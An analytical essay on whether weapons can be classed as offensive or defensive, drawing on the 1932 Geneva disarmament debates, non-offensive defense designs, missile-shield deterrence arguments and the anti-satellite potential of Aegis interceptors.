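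In a paper on disarmament, the League of Nations (1932) called tanks "a definitely offensive weapon" by origin, unlike the lighter armored cars that armies used for reconnaissance. But the delegates could not agree on which tanks to include.

| Delegations | Tanks they considered specially offensive | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| A large group | All | Tanks make surprise attacks far more dangerous |
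| Another large group, including Britain | Those above about 20 to 25 tons | Heavy tanks can crush obstacles and cross wide trenches; light ones are useful for police work |
| France | Only those of 70 tons or more | Nothing lighter could assault a modern fortress |

The French position suited a country that wanted to keep its tanks, but France also had a serious military argument. An army in a prepared position can arrange its antitank guns into a complete system, but it has to leave most of that protection behind when it advances. The attacker is then more exposed to the defender's tanks than the defender is to the attacker's, so tanks might be most useful in a counterattack. France even argued that the heaviest tanks could be strictly defensive, as mobile fortresses that moved along prepared routes to block a breach.

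A ban would also have been easy to evade. The experts estimated that, under favorable conditions, a country could begin producing improvised tanks in quantity within three weeks by converting tractors and other vehicles. Poland asked for measures to stop tractor factories from making tanks. Other delegates thought people greatly exaggerated the danger, because a converted tractor would always be worse than a real tank.

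Governments disagreed even about whether forts were defensive. Germany, which wanted to restrict French fortresses, argued that a fortress was offensive if its guns could fire across the border and the troops inside could quickly cross it. Belgium replied that a fortress is almost worthless for invading anyone, and that the more defensive a country's intentions are, the more of its resources it will put into fortresses. Italy took a middle position, arguing that frontier forts were defensive if the neighbor had similar ones and more offensive if it had none. Britain pointed out that Germany's proposal was really about troops and guns near the border. This was the most useful reply because it separated the troops and guns, which could move, from the fort itself.

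The distinction was no easier to draw for ships and aircraft. In February 1932, Britain, which relied on its surface fleet, proposed abolishing submarines, according to *British proposals at the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (2016), which cites a Dutch newspaper of the time. Naval experts from Britain, the United States and Japan later denied that battleships were offensive, although most other countries thought they were. The air commission concluded that all military aircraft could be used to some extent for attack, and that the danger depended on how much they could carry and whether they could reach their targets.

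Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the interwar talks, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister similarly said that any weapon could serve either purpose, and that the only way to tell which was to inquire into the intentions of the country that held it. Simon answered that although no precise line separated the two kinds, "all practical men and women" could recognize clear cases on either side.

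The record supports both Madariaga and Simon. Most countries agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly valuable to an attacker. According to the experts, a common 155-millimeter shell penetrated only 45 centimeters of concrete, and destroying the essential works of the strongest forts took guns of more than 320 millimeters, firing shells of over 500 kilograms. A country with many such guns on mobile mounts was well equipped to attack another country's fortresses. But a treaty needs one agreed line between legal and banned weapons, and the major powers wanted the weapons they valued to stay legal.

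The conference banned nothing, and Germany's withdrawal in October 1933 in effect ended it, as *British proposals at the Geneva Disarmament Conference* notes. Ter Borg blames the military experts of the major powers, who in her account gave up a chance to prevent war in order to save a handful of experimental tanks. She probably expects too much of a ban, since the Treaty of Versailles already forbade Germany to have tanks and Hitler built them anyway. But a general ban might have given better warning. While other countries kept tanks, Germany could say it only wanted equal rights. If no country had been allowed tanks, a German tank force would have been much harder to explain as anything but preparation for an attack.

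### Forts, tanks and air defenses in use

Four years after Germany complained about French forts, it was planning its own. According to Winston Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter German territory and would begin to feel differently about their foreign policies. Those countries had counted on France to threaten Germany from the west if Germany moved east.

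A fort can help an attacker by freeing troops to fight elsewhere. To use invented numbers, suppose that Germany had 100 divisions and needed 60 to guard the French border without forts, but only 20 with them. The forts would double the number of divisions free to move east, from 40 to 80, even if Germany bought no weapons that could cross a border. A minefield could do the same. The forts were still purely defensive weapons by Jervis's test, and they made France no easier to invade, except insofar as they sheltered German troops. But they were part of an offensive posture, and they mainly endangered Germany's other neighbors. A state that sees its neighbor build defenses therefore has to check what other forces the neighbor has.

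Tanks present the opposite problem, because peaceful states may need them. They led the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, but the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that a properly concentrated French armored reserve could have cut the Germans off and turned their victory into a disaster. France had told the Geneva conference that it needed tanks for such counterattacks, but when the Germans attacked, France had spread too many of its tanks among the infantry.

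Jervis accepted Brodie's point, but denied that it made tanks neutral. In 1940, France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none. But Germany, as the attacker, would have needed them even if France had had none, because nothing else gave it a chance of breaking through the French lines. This suggests comparing weapons by whether a state would still want them if its rival had none, rather than by whether both sides can use them.

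A peaceful state may have reasons to buy offensive weapons, so a neighbor who sees them cannot conclude much about its intentions. The state may want them to recover land lost at the start of a war, although Jervis thought it could sometimes wait to buy these until war seemed likely. It may have promised to attack if another state invades an ally. It may also fear that holding off an invader will not end the war unless it can hurt the invader at home. After the Civil War, many American naval officers believed that only destroying an enemy's commerce would force it to make peace.

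Antiaircraft missiles can support an attack, although they look more defensive than tanks because they can do nothing until enemy aircraft come within range. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield and protected its advancing soldiers from the Israeli air force. Calling the missiles offensive weapons would be misleading, since they could not have taken any ground themselves, but they removed Israel's means of stopping an army that could. Whether such air defenses are safe for neighboring countries therefore depends on how far they reach and what their owner could do under their protection.

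Militias are hard to classify for a different reason. Their short training, slow mobilization and light weapons suit them to home defense, and citizens who would fight an invader may not want to invade anyone. France argued between the world wars that an army of this kind was defensive, and Germany disagreed. Slow mobilization is better evidence that a militia is defensive than its members' apparent reluctance to invade, because a foreign observer can find out how many weeks mobilization takes but can only guess how the members would behave if their government told them an invasion was necessary.

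### Whether weapons have a character of their own

Jervis conceded that no simple and unambiguous definition of "defensive" is possible, and that in many cases nobody can reach a judgment. He could not classify navies, tactical air forces, or European arms for most of the period from 1871 to 1914. He thought it was often enough to ask "whether a weapon is more useful in attack or in defense".

Blagden (2021) recounts in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that early critics such as Jack Levy and John Mearsheimer objected that the offensive and defensive qualities of new technology are hard to measure and ultimately impossible to separate. A common rule of thumb holds that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Lieber challenged this rule in *Grasping the Technological Peace* by examining railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. Attackers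 need mobility to concentrate their forces and exploit a breakthrough, but defenders also need it to reinforce threatened points and counterattack. Both sides need firepower too, defenders to slow an advance and attackers to break through before reinforcements arrive.

Lieber's argument is a good reason not to sort weapons by mobility alone, but it doesn't refute the territorial test. Mobility is useful for defense but necessary for attack. A state that gave up all its mobile forces could not invade anyone, but it could still try to defend itself, though perhaps with ruinous losses. Lieber's argument explains why few states would give up those forces, and so why purely defensive postures are rare.

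Lieber also argues that technology does not determine whether states attack. He studied Prussia's wars of 1864 to 1871 and Germany's decisions for war in 1914 and 1939. According to Blagden, he found that leaders wanted to improve their state's position for political reasons and used whatever technology they had. Lieber calls this "technological opportunism", and it applies even to forts, because they free troops for use elsewhere. But if governments shape their forces to suit their plans, the forces should be some evidence of the plans. In the 1930s, for example, observers could have seen that Germany had tanks as well as forts.

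Offensive realists, who hold that great powers seize power whenever they can, reply that an aggressor will arrange its forces to look peaceful. They add that a state can use defensive forces offensively, and that its leaders may change their minds. Blagden rejects much of their theory but agrees that posture is an unreliable signal of intent. These objections would hold even if everyone agreed which weapons were offensive, because they concern what an observer can infer about intentions.

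A state that cannot attack is more reassuring to its neighbors than one that merely says it will not. Suppose that a state with only forts and militia would need twelve months to build an invasion force, and that its neighbor would notice after three. The neighbor would have nine months to respond, whatever the first state had intended. If the state could convert its forces in three weeks, the neighbor might notice only when the invasion began. A defensive posture is therefore more reassuring the longer it takes to change and the easier the change is to see. Immobility can also be defined more exactly in this way, since a gun that needs only a different mount is much less fixed than a tunnel.

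Shiping Tang's view is compatible with much of the skeptics' case. As Blagden summarizes it, a weapon considered purely as technology may be neither offensive nor defensive, but people give it a purpose when they build it into a posture, and outsiders may be able to recognize that purpose. Blagden adds that geography matters as much as technology. The German army that seized France with relative ease could not do the same to Britain across the English Channel. The same forces can be a deadly threat to one neighbor and a much smaller one to another, so it makes little sense to call a posture offensive without saying toward whom.

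Lynn-Jones argues that offense-defense theory does not depend on classifying weapons. This is true of the offense-defense balance, because an analyst can estimate the resources conquest would require while treating every weapon as usable for both attack and defense. But Jervis's larger claim, that distinguishability nearly abolishes the security dilemma, does depend on outsiders being able to recognize defensive postures, even if they cannot classify every weapon.

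Comparing degrees of offensiveness is enough for some purposes but not others. It was not enough at Geneva, where more than fifty governments would have had to agree on the same tonnage. A single state that wants to reassure its neighbors has an easier task, because it does not need to know exactly where the line between offensive and defensive is if it stays well on the defensive side.

### Non-offensive defense

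In the 1980s, West European researchers tried to design such a posture. NATO and its Soviet-led rival, the Warsaw Pact, had both adopted plans for deep counterattacks, so each had forces that could drive far into the other's territory even if it only meant to defend itself. Both were also installing new nuclear missiles in Europe. The researchers' proposals went by several names, including "non-offensive defense" and "confidence-building defense".

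Lutz Unterseher and a study group he chaired in Bonn worked out one of the more detailed designs. A large network of lightly armed troops would cover the home territory, with prepared positions and short, protected supply lines. A smaller number of tank units would move inside the network and depend on it. The Dutch physicist Egbert Boeker called this a "spider-in-the-web" approach, because a spider is deadly only in its web.

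Outsiders would judge the design by how many heavy units there were, how large they were and whether they could fight without the network, so nobody had to decide whether a tank is a defensive weapon. Much of this could be observed in peacetime. The side that adopted the design would also not have to match its rival tank for tank, so it could cut its heavy forces first and wait to see whether the rival followed. Reviewers, including a group of officers working for Austria's National Defence Academy, judged that the plan could work militarily and make Central Europe more stable. Computer studies at the German armed forces' university in Munich broadly supported this judgment, but the design was never tested against a real invasion.

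Governments took up parts of the idea. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proclaimed a defensive military doctrine, and in December 1988 he announced that he would substantially cut Soviet forces in Europe and restructure the rest to be more defensive. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that the Bonn group's ideas had significantly influenced Andrei Kokoshin, one of Gorbachev's advisers. In the negotiations on conventional forces in Europe, NATO tried to limit weapons with offensive capabilities.

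Gorbachev's new military structure is the most encouraging case for a posture that other states can recognize as defensive, but he changed so much else in Soviet policy that it is hard to say how much the structure alone reassured anyone. Lynn-Jones wrote in 2001 that it was unclear whether any state had ever successfully used a defensive posture to show peaceful intentions. Unterseher and two American colleagues, Carl Conetta and Charles Knight, later drafted plans for the Middle East, southern Africa, the former Yugoslavia and Korea. Ter Borg thought in 1992 that the approach had another chance, but that it was already slipping away.

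The design also shares a weakness with the German forts of the 1930s. If the network holds the border well, it frees the heavy units for other work, and a later government could enlarge those units while keeping the network. Neighbors would probably see this coming, but they would still have to respond in time. States with distant allies face a different problem. Conetta asked in 1995 whether non-offensive defense was compatible with the global power of the United States, which had promised to defend countries across two oceans. The United States could not keep that promise with troops that can fight only in their home network, and the ships and aircraft it would need could also be used to attack.

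## Why a missile shield can threaten a rival that relies on retaliation

Jervis classed missile defenses for cities as predominantly offensive, even though an interceptor cannot capture or hold land and is therefore about as defensive as a weapon can be by his territorial test. Under mutual deterrence, each rival's safety depends on its ability to retaliate, so a shield over one rival's cities makes the other less safe.

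### How retaliation reverses the labels

Between the world wars, most statesmen regarded weapons that threatened civilians as offensive. Jervis thought this view was reasonable then but stopped being true once neither side could protect its civilians. A state that fires at its rival's cities will lose its own, so it can credibly threaten to fire only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies, not to make the rival give up something it already holds. Missiles aimed at cities therefore help each side keep what it has but not take more.

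A state that could save its own population, through damage limitation or shelters, would no longer be restrained by the threat of retaliation and might be able to change the status quo. "In the context of deterrence," Jervis wrote, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense." Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* shortened the idea to "offense is good and defense bad". That is too simple, because the danger depends on whether a weapon threatens the other side's ability to retaliate. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles is dangerous, while a defense that covers only missile silos is much less so.

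| Weapon or measure | Character when both sides rely on retaliation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors or shelters for cities | Mainly offensive | They reduce the harm that retaliation can do |
| Interceptors for missile silos | Mainly defensive | They preserve the ability to retaliate |
| Hardened silos, warning systems | Purely defensive | They don't make a first strike easier |
| Highly accurate warheads | Mainly offensive | They can destroy missiles in their silos |
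| Land-based missiles | Both | They can hit cities in retaliation or silos in a first strike |
| Submarine-launched missiles | Defensive | They can retaliate but cannot find the other side's submarines |
| Anti-submarine forces | Offensive | They can find the submarines that would retaliate |

Many analysts favored missiles with several warheads that all fall on one target, because these help to get past a city's defenses. The same analysts opposed missiles that can send each warhead to a separate target, because one such missile can attack several silos.

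Submarines offered the clearest separation between offensive and defensive forces. One side's submarine missiles could not attack the other's, so each side could build as many as it liked without obliging the other to respond. Jervis admitted that anti-submarine forces complicated this distinction. A peaceful state might study how to hunt submarines to learn whether its own were safe. American officials also wanted to keep the sea lanes open in a long European war, which meant sinking Soviet submarines that carried no nuclear missiles. Jervis thought it difficult but not impossible to build a force that could do this without endangering the submarines that did carry them. He suggested that the United States might gain by giving up some ability to meet an unlikely threat in order to reassure the Soviet Union.

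Jervis's classification also assumes that a nuclear war would be all-out. In the 1970s the American defense secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted to be able to strike a few selected targets. If a nuclear war could stay limited, the side with more missiles could gradually wear the other down, and submarine missiles would then be useful for changing the status quo as well as protecting it. Jervis conceded this but replied that a limited war requires both sides to believe in its limits. If American leaders consistently called limited nuclear war mad, Soviet leaders could not count on a small strike bringing only a small reply.

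The United States never relied only on the threat to destroy cities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, mutual assured destruction had become one of many competing American strategies as the arsenal grew larger and more accurate. A rival assessing an American shield therefore also has to consider the American missiles that could destroy much of its force before it could be launched.

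### What a leaky shield can do

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 200 interceptors, fires one at each incoming warhead, and hits 90 percent of the time. Its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival strikes first with all of them, the interceptors destroy 180 and 820 get through. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys all but 100 of the rival's warheads, the rival can retaliate with only those 100. The interceptors destroy 90 and 10 get through.

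The shield stops more warheads in a first strike than in a weakened retaliation, but it does much more good against the retaliation. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, American leaders have long known that 100 nuclear weapons or fewer would destroy their country. The shield cuts the first strike from 1,000 warheads to 820, but it cuts the retaliation to 10. Ten nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, and fear of them might deter any government in ordinary times. But a government convinced that war was coming anyway might strike first to face 10 explosions rather than 820.

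John Pike, an American space policy analyst, made this argument in a debate published as *Star Wars* (1986), quoting a saying that "a leaking umbrella is more effective against a drizzle than a downpour". He said that most Soviet warheads were on land, where the new American submarine missile, Trident II, could destroy them, and that Soviet submarines were noisy and Soviet bombers old. He thought that adding a shield might let the United States strike first with little to fear by the middle or late 1990s. Pike opposed the shield and his forecast was speculative, but submarine missiles had become more accurate since Jervis wrote. Jervis had called them defensive partly because they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, whereas Trident II was accurate enough to do so.

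The rival can try to restore its retaliation, with results that depend on how it does so.

| What the rival launches | Warheads destroyed | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| First strike with 1,000 warheads | 180 | 820 |
| Retaliation with 100 warheads | 90 | 10 |
| Retaliation with 280 warheads | 180 | 100 |
| Retaliation with 100 warheads and 300 convincing decoys | 45 | 55 |

To get 100 warheads through again, the rival needs 280 to survive. If only one in ten survives a first strike, it has to own 2,800, and the shield's owner will see the rival's arsenal nearly triple. If the rival puts the new warheads on submarines that nobody can find, it needs only 180 more. Decoys may cost even less. If 400 objects all look like warheads, 200 interceptors will engage only about half of the real ones.

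A small shield is much less threatening to a rival with a large force that can survive an attack than to one with only a few missiles. *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Glaser and Fetter, 2001) examined a Clinton administration plan for 100 to 250 interceptors, meant to stop a handful of missiles from a state such as North Korea. Even if all 250 worked perfectly, Russia could get 1,250 of 1,500 warheads through. China had only about 20 missiles able to reach the United States, each with one warhead, so the same shield could have stopped all of them.

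Even Russia's position was less comfortable than this, for two reasons. Much of its force was highly vulnerable to an American attack, so the number of warheads that would survive mattered more than the number it owned. The large radars and satellites that guide interceptors can also take much longer to build than the interceptors, so a state that has built them for a small shield can expand it into a large one sooner, much as a country with mobile mounts in storage could quickly make its fixed guns mobile. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, restricted radars for this reason.

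### The case for protecting people

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked whether free people could live without depending on the threat of instant retaliation. He wanted to intercept Soviet missiles before they reached American or allied soil, and he called on scientists to find the means of "rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". The speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, quotes the speech and examines the program.

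The moral argument for a shield is that a government should protect its people instead of promising to avenge them by killing millions of others. President George W. Bush, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said in 2001 that security should not rest only on the "grim premise" of being able to destroy one's enemies. Deterrence can also fail by accident. *When the world's at stake* lists several near-misses, including the Cuban missile crisis and a 1983 computer warning of an American attack, which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded. If deterrence fails, a country without a shield has nothing left to limit the damage. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that even a limited nationwide defense would probably stop a very small accidental or unauthorized launch. A shield built for that purpose could be too small to threaten a large rival's ability to retaliate.

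American officials planned to look for defenses that cost less than the weapons needed to get past them, and to decide in the early or mid-1990s whether to develop them for deployment. They would then negotiate with the Soviet Union so that both sides could build defenses while cutting their missiles. The two countries would lose the ability to destroy each other only after very deep cuts. American officials believed the United States would gain even if Soviet leaders refused to negotiate, because fewer and fewer Soviet warheads would get through if both sides spent the same amount.

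Advocates also argued that a partial shield would strengthen deterrence long before it could protect everyone. A shield deters by denial, which means convincing an attacker that the attack will not achieve its purpose, whereas retaliation deters by threatening punishment. In 1985 the Defense Department estimated that the Soviet Union's SS-18 missiles could destroy 80 percent of America's Minuteman missiles in their silos. A defense that saved an unpredictable number of them would leave a Soviet planner much less sure of what a first strike would accomplish.

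Some supporters hoped for three or four layers of defense, each stopping 80 percent of the warheads that reached it. With three layers, only 8 warheads in 1,000 would get through. This assumes that each layer fails independently and none runs out of interceptors, which is optimistic, since a decoy that fools one layer may well fool the next. But the argument from denial doesn't depend on the figure being right, because an attacker who thinks it might be right has a reason to hesitate.

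*Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, disputes the claim that shields make crises more dangerous. It argues that "the root of crisis instability is the absence of strategic defenses". If both sides have only offensive weapons, each has a reason to launch quickly, before it loses its missiles on the ground. In a severe crisis, fear could overwhelm the calculations that normally keep leaders cautious. A state with protected forces could wait, as Britain could behind the Channel after the Napoleonic Wars. This is a good argument for defending silos but a weaker one for defending cities, because a city shield does not protect missiles on the ground.

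The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organization, has continued to make this case. Its president in 1985, Colin Gray, sat on the advisory panel for the congressional study. In a paper for the institute (2021), Keith Payne criticized a "stability paradigm" that treats even civil defense shelters as destabilizing. The institute (2022) also objected that a policy of mutual vulnerability with China assumes all rational leaders will be extremely cautious. It later (2026) urged the United States to stop calling missile defenses destabilizing and supported President Trump's Golden Dome, a plan to defend Americans against Russian and Chinese missiles as well as smaller threats.

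### What the two sides dispute

The critics accepted that it would be better to live without the threat of destruction, but they doubted that a shield could remove it, and many thought that trying would make war more likely. Charles Glaser separated these two doubts in the title of a 1984 article, *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, and published *Do We Want the Missile Defenses We Can Build?* in 1985. In their later article, Glaser and Fetter set out the critics' three main Cold War arguments, which concerned cost, the temptation to strike first, and political hostility.

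Glaser and Fetter considered cost the strongest argument against a missile shield. Even if the United States built one that could stop the existing Soviet force, the Soviet Union could defeat the shield for much less than it cost to build. Both countries would spend more, and Americans would be as vulnerable as before. Glaser and Fetter concluded that the United States had never preferred deterrence to defense and had accepted vulnerability mainly because it could not defend itself.

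The Reagan administration accepted the same test. Its arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, said that adding to the defense had to be cheap enough that the other side would have no incentive to add missiles to overcome it. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a shield could meet the test. The Office of Technology Assessment leaned toward the critics on the most ambitious goal, finding that protecting all or nearly all American cities did not appear feasible unless the Soviet Union limited its forces.

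The political argument depended on what Soviet leaders wanted. Each government would know that its own shield was meant to save lives, but could reasonably suspect the other of seeking an advantage that would let it challenge the status quo. Many SDI supporters thought that the Soviet Union had been pursuing superiority for years and already had a first-strike capability against American land-based missiles. If they were right, there was little misunderstanding for a shield to make worse. Critics answered that neither country could gain a usable advantage while each could still destroy the other with several kinds of weapon, and that the United States could protect its land-based missiles in other ways, such as making them mobile.

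Supporters and critics also disagreed about how a planner would respond to doubt that an attack would work. Supporters expected him to refrain from attacking, while critics expected him to ask for more missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that both could be right, since doubt gives a government less reason to attack now but also a reason to build up its forces for later. Supporters also thought that shields would persuade the Soviet Union to trade away missiles that were becoming obsolete, while critics thought it would build more of them to preserve its ability to retaliate.

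### Partial shields in a crisis

The temptation to strike first depends heavily on what a shield can protect. The Office of Technology Assessment compared four levels of defense without considering whether anyone could build or afford them. For most of the analysis, it assumed that both superpowers had about the same level.

| Level | What the defense can protect | Likely effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
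| 1 | Some land-based missiles, but few or no cities | Somewhat stabilizing, if exposed missiles were a danger |
| 2 | Most land-based missiles or many cities, but not both | Possibly very unstable |
| 3 | Most land-based missiles and some cities | Quite stable |
| 4 | Nearly all military targets and cities | Little reason to strike first |

The second level is dangerous because the same interceptors protect a state better if it strikes first. If it waits, it has to divide them between its missiles and its cities without knowing which the rival will attack. Once it has fired first, its silos are empty, so it can use all the interceptors to protect its cities against whatever the rival has left. In the worst case, each side might think it could survive only by striking first. This level is hard to avoid because a country may have to spend years there on the way to a better shield.

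A shield on one side only can also frighten the other into attacking. If the United States had much better defenses, Soviet leaders might fear an American first strike. They might then attack to reduce the damage they expected to suffer, or to use up American interceptors while they still had enough missiles to threaten a second attack. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought that an American advantage should make a crisis more stable if Soviet leaders were sure that the United States would never strike first.

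Like Jervis, the congressional analysts preferred defending missiles to defending cities. A state that protected its cities but left its missiles exposed would have a strong reason to fire them before they were destroyed. But the analysts warned that Soviet planners might mistake an American silo defense for the beginning of a national shield, and build more missiles in advance, unless it was designed so that it clearly could not protect anything else. A short-range interceptor beside a silo far from any large city is easier to recognize as a silo defense than one that can cover half a continent.

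The analysts declined to say whether missile defenses would make crises safer or more dangerous overall. The answer would depend on both sides' offensive and defensive forces and on what each side's leaders thought the other would do with them, which was more than one study could work through. Both camps wanted a stronger conclusion, but this one undermines any claim that missile defenses are stabilizing or destabilizing in general.

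### How a shield changes bargaining

A state with a shield may gain an advantage even if it never considers a first strike. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) modeled a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state. Neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately, but each can prolong the crisis, which raises the risk that it will get out of control. The state willing to run the larger risk wins, unless the crisis gets out of control first.

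Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of nuclear attack it would accept to win. If *w* is the value of winning, *s* the loss from backing down and *d* the loss from a nuclear attack, resolve is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*). A shield that prevents a share *e* of the damage reduces the loss from an attack to (1 − *e*)*d*. As an invented example, let *w* be 10, *s* be 0 and *d* be 90. Without a shield, the United States would accept a risk of up to 10 percent. It would accept up to 18 percent with a shield that prevents half the damage, and up to 53 percent with one that prevents 90 percent.

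The small state is therefore more likely to back down, as advocates of missile defense expect, but the crisis can also become more dangerous. If the small state clearly cares more about the dispute, the United States will not push hard, and the risk stays low. A fairly good shield narrows the gap in resolve, so each side can hope the other will give way, and both keep going. The risk of attack falls again only when the shield is so good that the United States is clearly more determined. Powell finds that against a very determined opponent, the shield must be virtually flawless to make an attack less likely than it would be with no shield.

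A shield may even lead to more nuclear weapons reaching American soil if it makes the United States willing to take greater risks. Suppose the United States would back down at a 1 percent risk of attack without a shield, but only at a 10 percent risk with a shield that stops half of all attacks. The chance of a weapon getting through would rise from 1 percent to 5 percent. If the shield stopped 95 percent of attacks, the chance would fall to 0.5 percent. The design requirement for the shield planned at the time was 95 percent, but former defense secretary William Perry expected it to stop only 80 to 90 percent in tests and much less in operation.

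American leaders could understand all this and still want the shield, because in Powell's model it raises their overall expected payoff. They win more disputes but also face a higher chance of losing a city. The result doesn't require them to overestimate how well the shield works, a danger Glaser and Fetter had warned about. It depends on assumed values, though, and Powell calls the numerical results only suggestive.

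The model does not apply directly to a large nuclear power, whose missiles might overwhelm the shield. In the earlier example, 200 interceptors stop 18 percent of 1,000 warheads but 90 percent of 100, so the shield's effectiveness depends on how much of the rival's force survives. But the model does support one fear that Jervis's reversal implies, that a state with a good shield can demand more from others even if it has no wish to attack them.

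### If large shields became cheap

In 1985, a large missile shield would have required major advances in computing, and most analysts thought its software would be extremely hard to write. If artificial intelligence could solve these problems and also make interceptors much cheaper, the argument from cost might no longer hold. But artificial intelligence would have to lower the cost of defense more than the cost of attack, because cheaper missiles and better decoys would help the rival.

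Suppose that defense did become much cheaper, so that an interceptor cost 1 and a warhead that could survive a first strike cost 10. A rival that spent 100 would add 10 warheads, and the owner of the shield could offset them by spending about 11 on interceptors that hit 90 percent of the time. The shield would no longer be futile, but it would threaten the rival more, because the rival could no longer restore its ability to retaliate by buying more missiles, as it can while shields are expensive. The rival would then resemble Van Evera's declining state, which may decide to fight before it becomes weaker.

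The rival could also look for other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, such as low-flying cruise missiles or smuggling. Glaser and Fetter estimated that a well-planned attempt to smuggle a weapon into the United States would succeed at least 90 percent of the time. But smuggled weapons are a poor substitute for missiles as a deterrent. They work only if nobody finds them, so the rival can't show that it has them, and it has to trust agents abroad to detonate them only when ordered.

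## Defenses that can reach targets anywhere

Jervis's territorial test works for a fort, which can keep an invader out but can't enter anyone else's land. It gives odd results for defenses that operate far from home. An interceptor in orbit can't capture land, and neither can a government hacker who breaks into a rival's computers to see attacks coming. The test therefore classifies both as defensive, even though the interceptor passes over other countries and the hacker operates inside their computers.

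A fort is limited in three ways. Its guns reach only a few kilometers, they are good for little except stopping troops and vehicles, and they fire only on those who approach. A defense that works at a distance may keep some of these limits and lose others, so it helps to consider separately its reach (where it can act), its target range (what it can destroy or disable), and discretion (who chooses the targets, and how freely).

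| Defense | Reach | Target range | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort with fixed guns | A few kilometers | Troops and vehicles | The owner, but only against those who approach |
| Ship-based missile interceptor | Space above wherever the ship can sail | Warheads and many satellites | The owner |
| Interceptors in orbit | Everywhere between two latitudes | Rising rockets, perhaps satellites | The owner, mostly through rules set in advance |
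| Asteroid deflection | Asteroids that pass near Earth | Potentially any place on Earth | Whoever runs the mission, over several years |
| Intrusion into a rival's network | Any network the intruder can enter | Whatever the network controls | The intruder, who can change plans unseen |
| AI that finds software flaws | Any software it can examine | Whatever depends on that software | The user, within limits the developer sets |

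### Interceptors that can hit satellites

In early 2008 USA-193, an American intelligence satellite that had been out of control since its launch, was about to fall back to Earth. The Bush administration said its leftover hydrazine fuel might survive the fall and hurt someone. On February 20 the cruiser *Lake Erie* destroyed the satellite at an altitude of 240 kilometers with an SM-3, a missile designed to intercept warheads. According to *The AntiSatellite Capability of the Phased Adaptive Approach Missile Defense System* (Grego 2011), the navy had to modify only the software. Any of the 21 ships that then carried the Aegis missile defense system could have done the same.

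Some observers doubted that safety was the real reason. China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites in January 2007, at an altitude of 864 kilometers (NDU Press, 2023), and China and Russia had proposed a treaty against attacking satellites a week before the American shot. Gallagher and Sankaran note in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* that, whatever the motive, the operation showed how quickly the United States could turn an interceptor into an anti-satellite weapon.

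Missile interceptors can also hit satellites because a long-range missile's warhead spends most of its flight in space, at speeds and altitudes similar to those of a satellite in low orbit. The SM-3 interceptor finds its target with an infrared sensor and destroys it by collision, which works on either. The satellite is the easier target because its orbit is predictable, so an attacker can track it in advance, choose when to fire and shoot again after a miss. It also has no decoys, which a missile can release alongside its warheads. A system that performs poorly against missiles could therefore still be effective against satellites.

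Grego estimates how high an interceptor can go by assuming that all its kinetic energy turns into height. If *v* is its speed when the engine stops and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, it reaches roughly *v*²/2*g*, or somewhat more because gravity weakens with altitude. The altitudes below come from this method.

| Speed when the engine stops | Greatest altitude | Satellites within reach |
|---|---|---|
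| 3.0–3.5 km/s (early SM-3 versions) | About 490–690 km | The relatively few that come down to 600 km or lower |
| 4.5 km/s (low estimate for the SM-3 Block IIA) | About 1,230 km | The vast majority of those in low orbit |
| 5.5 km/s (high estimate for the Block IIA) | About 2,030 km | All of those in low orbit |

An interceptor aimed at a warhead may have to use much of its speed to travel sideways, but a crew targeting a satellite can wait until the satellite passes overhead, which most low satellites do twice a day. The larger American interceptors in Alaska and California can also reach nearly any satellite in low orbit.

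The threat to satellites depends on the number of interceptors as well as the altitude they can reach. In 2011 China had 49 working satellites in low orbit and Russia had 43. The United States planned to equip 43 ships with Aegis missile defenses, each with about 90 or more launch tubes, and could have positioned the ships to attack many satellites almost at once. It planned to have only 29 Block IIA missiles by 2020, but it could add more in the empty tubes without building new ships or bases.

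The United States had reasons not to use this ability. Destroying a ten-ton satellite could double the amount of large debris in low orbit, endangering American satellites too, so Grego thought an attack unlikely outside a major war. The navy reportedly did not intend to make the 2008 software a standard option, but no formal policy ruled it out, and other governments could assume that the navy could reinstall it. In 2022 the United States pledged to stop destructive anti-satellite tests, and Japan, Canada and others followed, according to *Strategic Vulnerabilities in Space* (Khalid 2025). The pledge made debris less likely but did not reduce the interceptors' ability to destroy satellites.

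Both superpowers developed nuclear-tipped interceptors in the 1960s that could also destroy satellites, yet Gallagher and Sankaran report that no state has ever deliberately destroyed another's satellite. However, the countries with the most capable anti-satellite weapons would be most tempted to use them in a major war against each other, and they have not fought one in that time.

Aegis also shows how easily an analyst can underestimate the variety of targets a weapon can hit. The navy had already used an early version to destroy a satellite, after changing only its software, when Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, cited Aegis as a defense that can do only a few things. He argues that deploying it can signal an intention to defend against a specific threat, because it would be bad at stopping longer-range missiles or at attacking. This describes the early versions reasonably well as defenses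 against missiles, but not as weapons that could also hit satellites.

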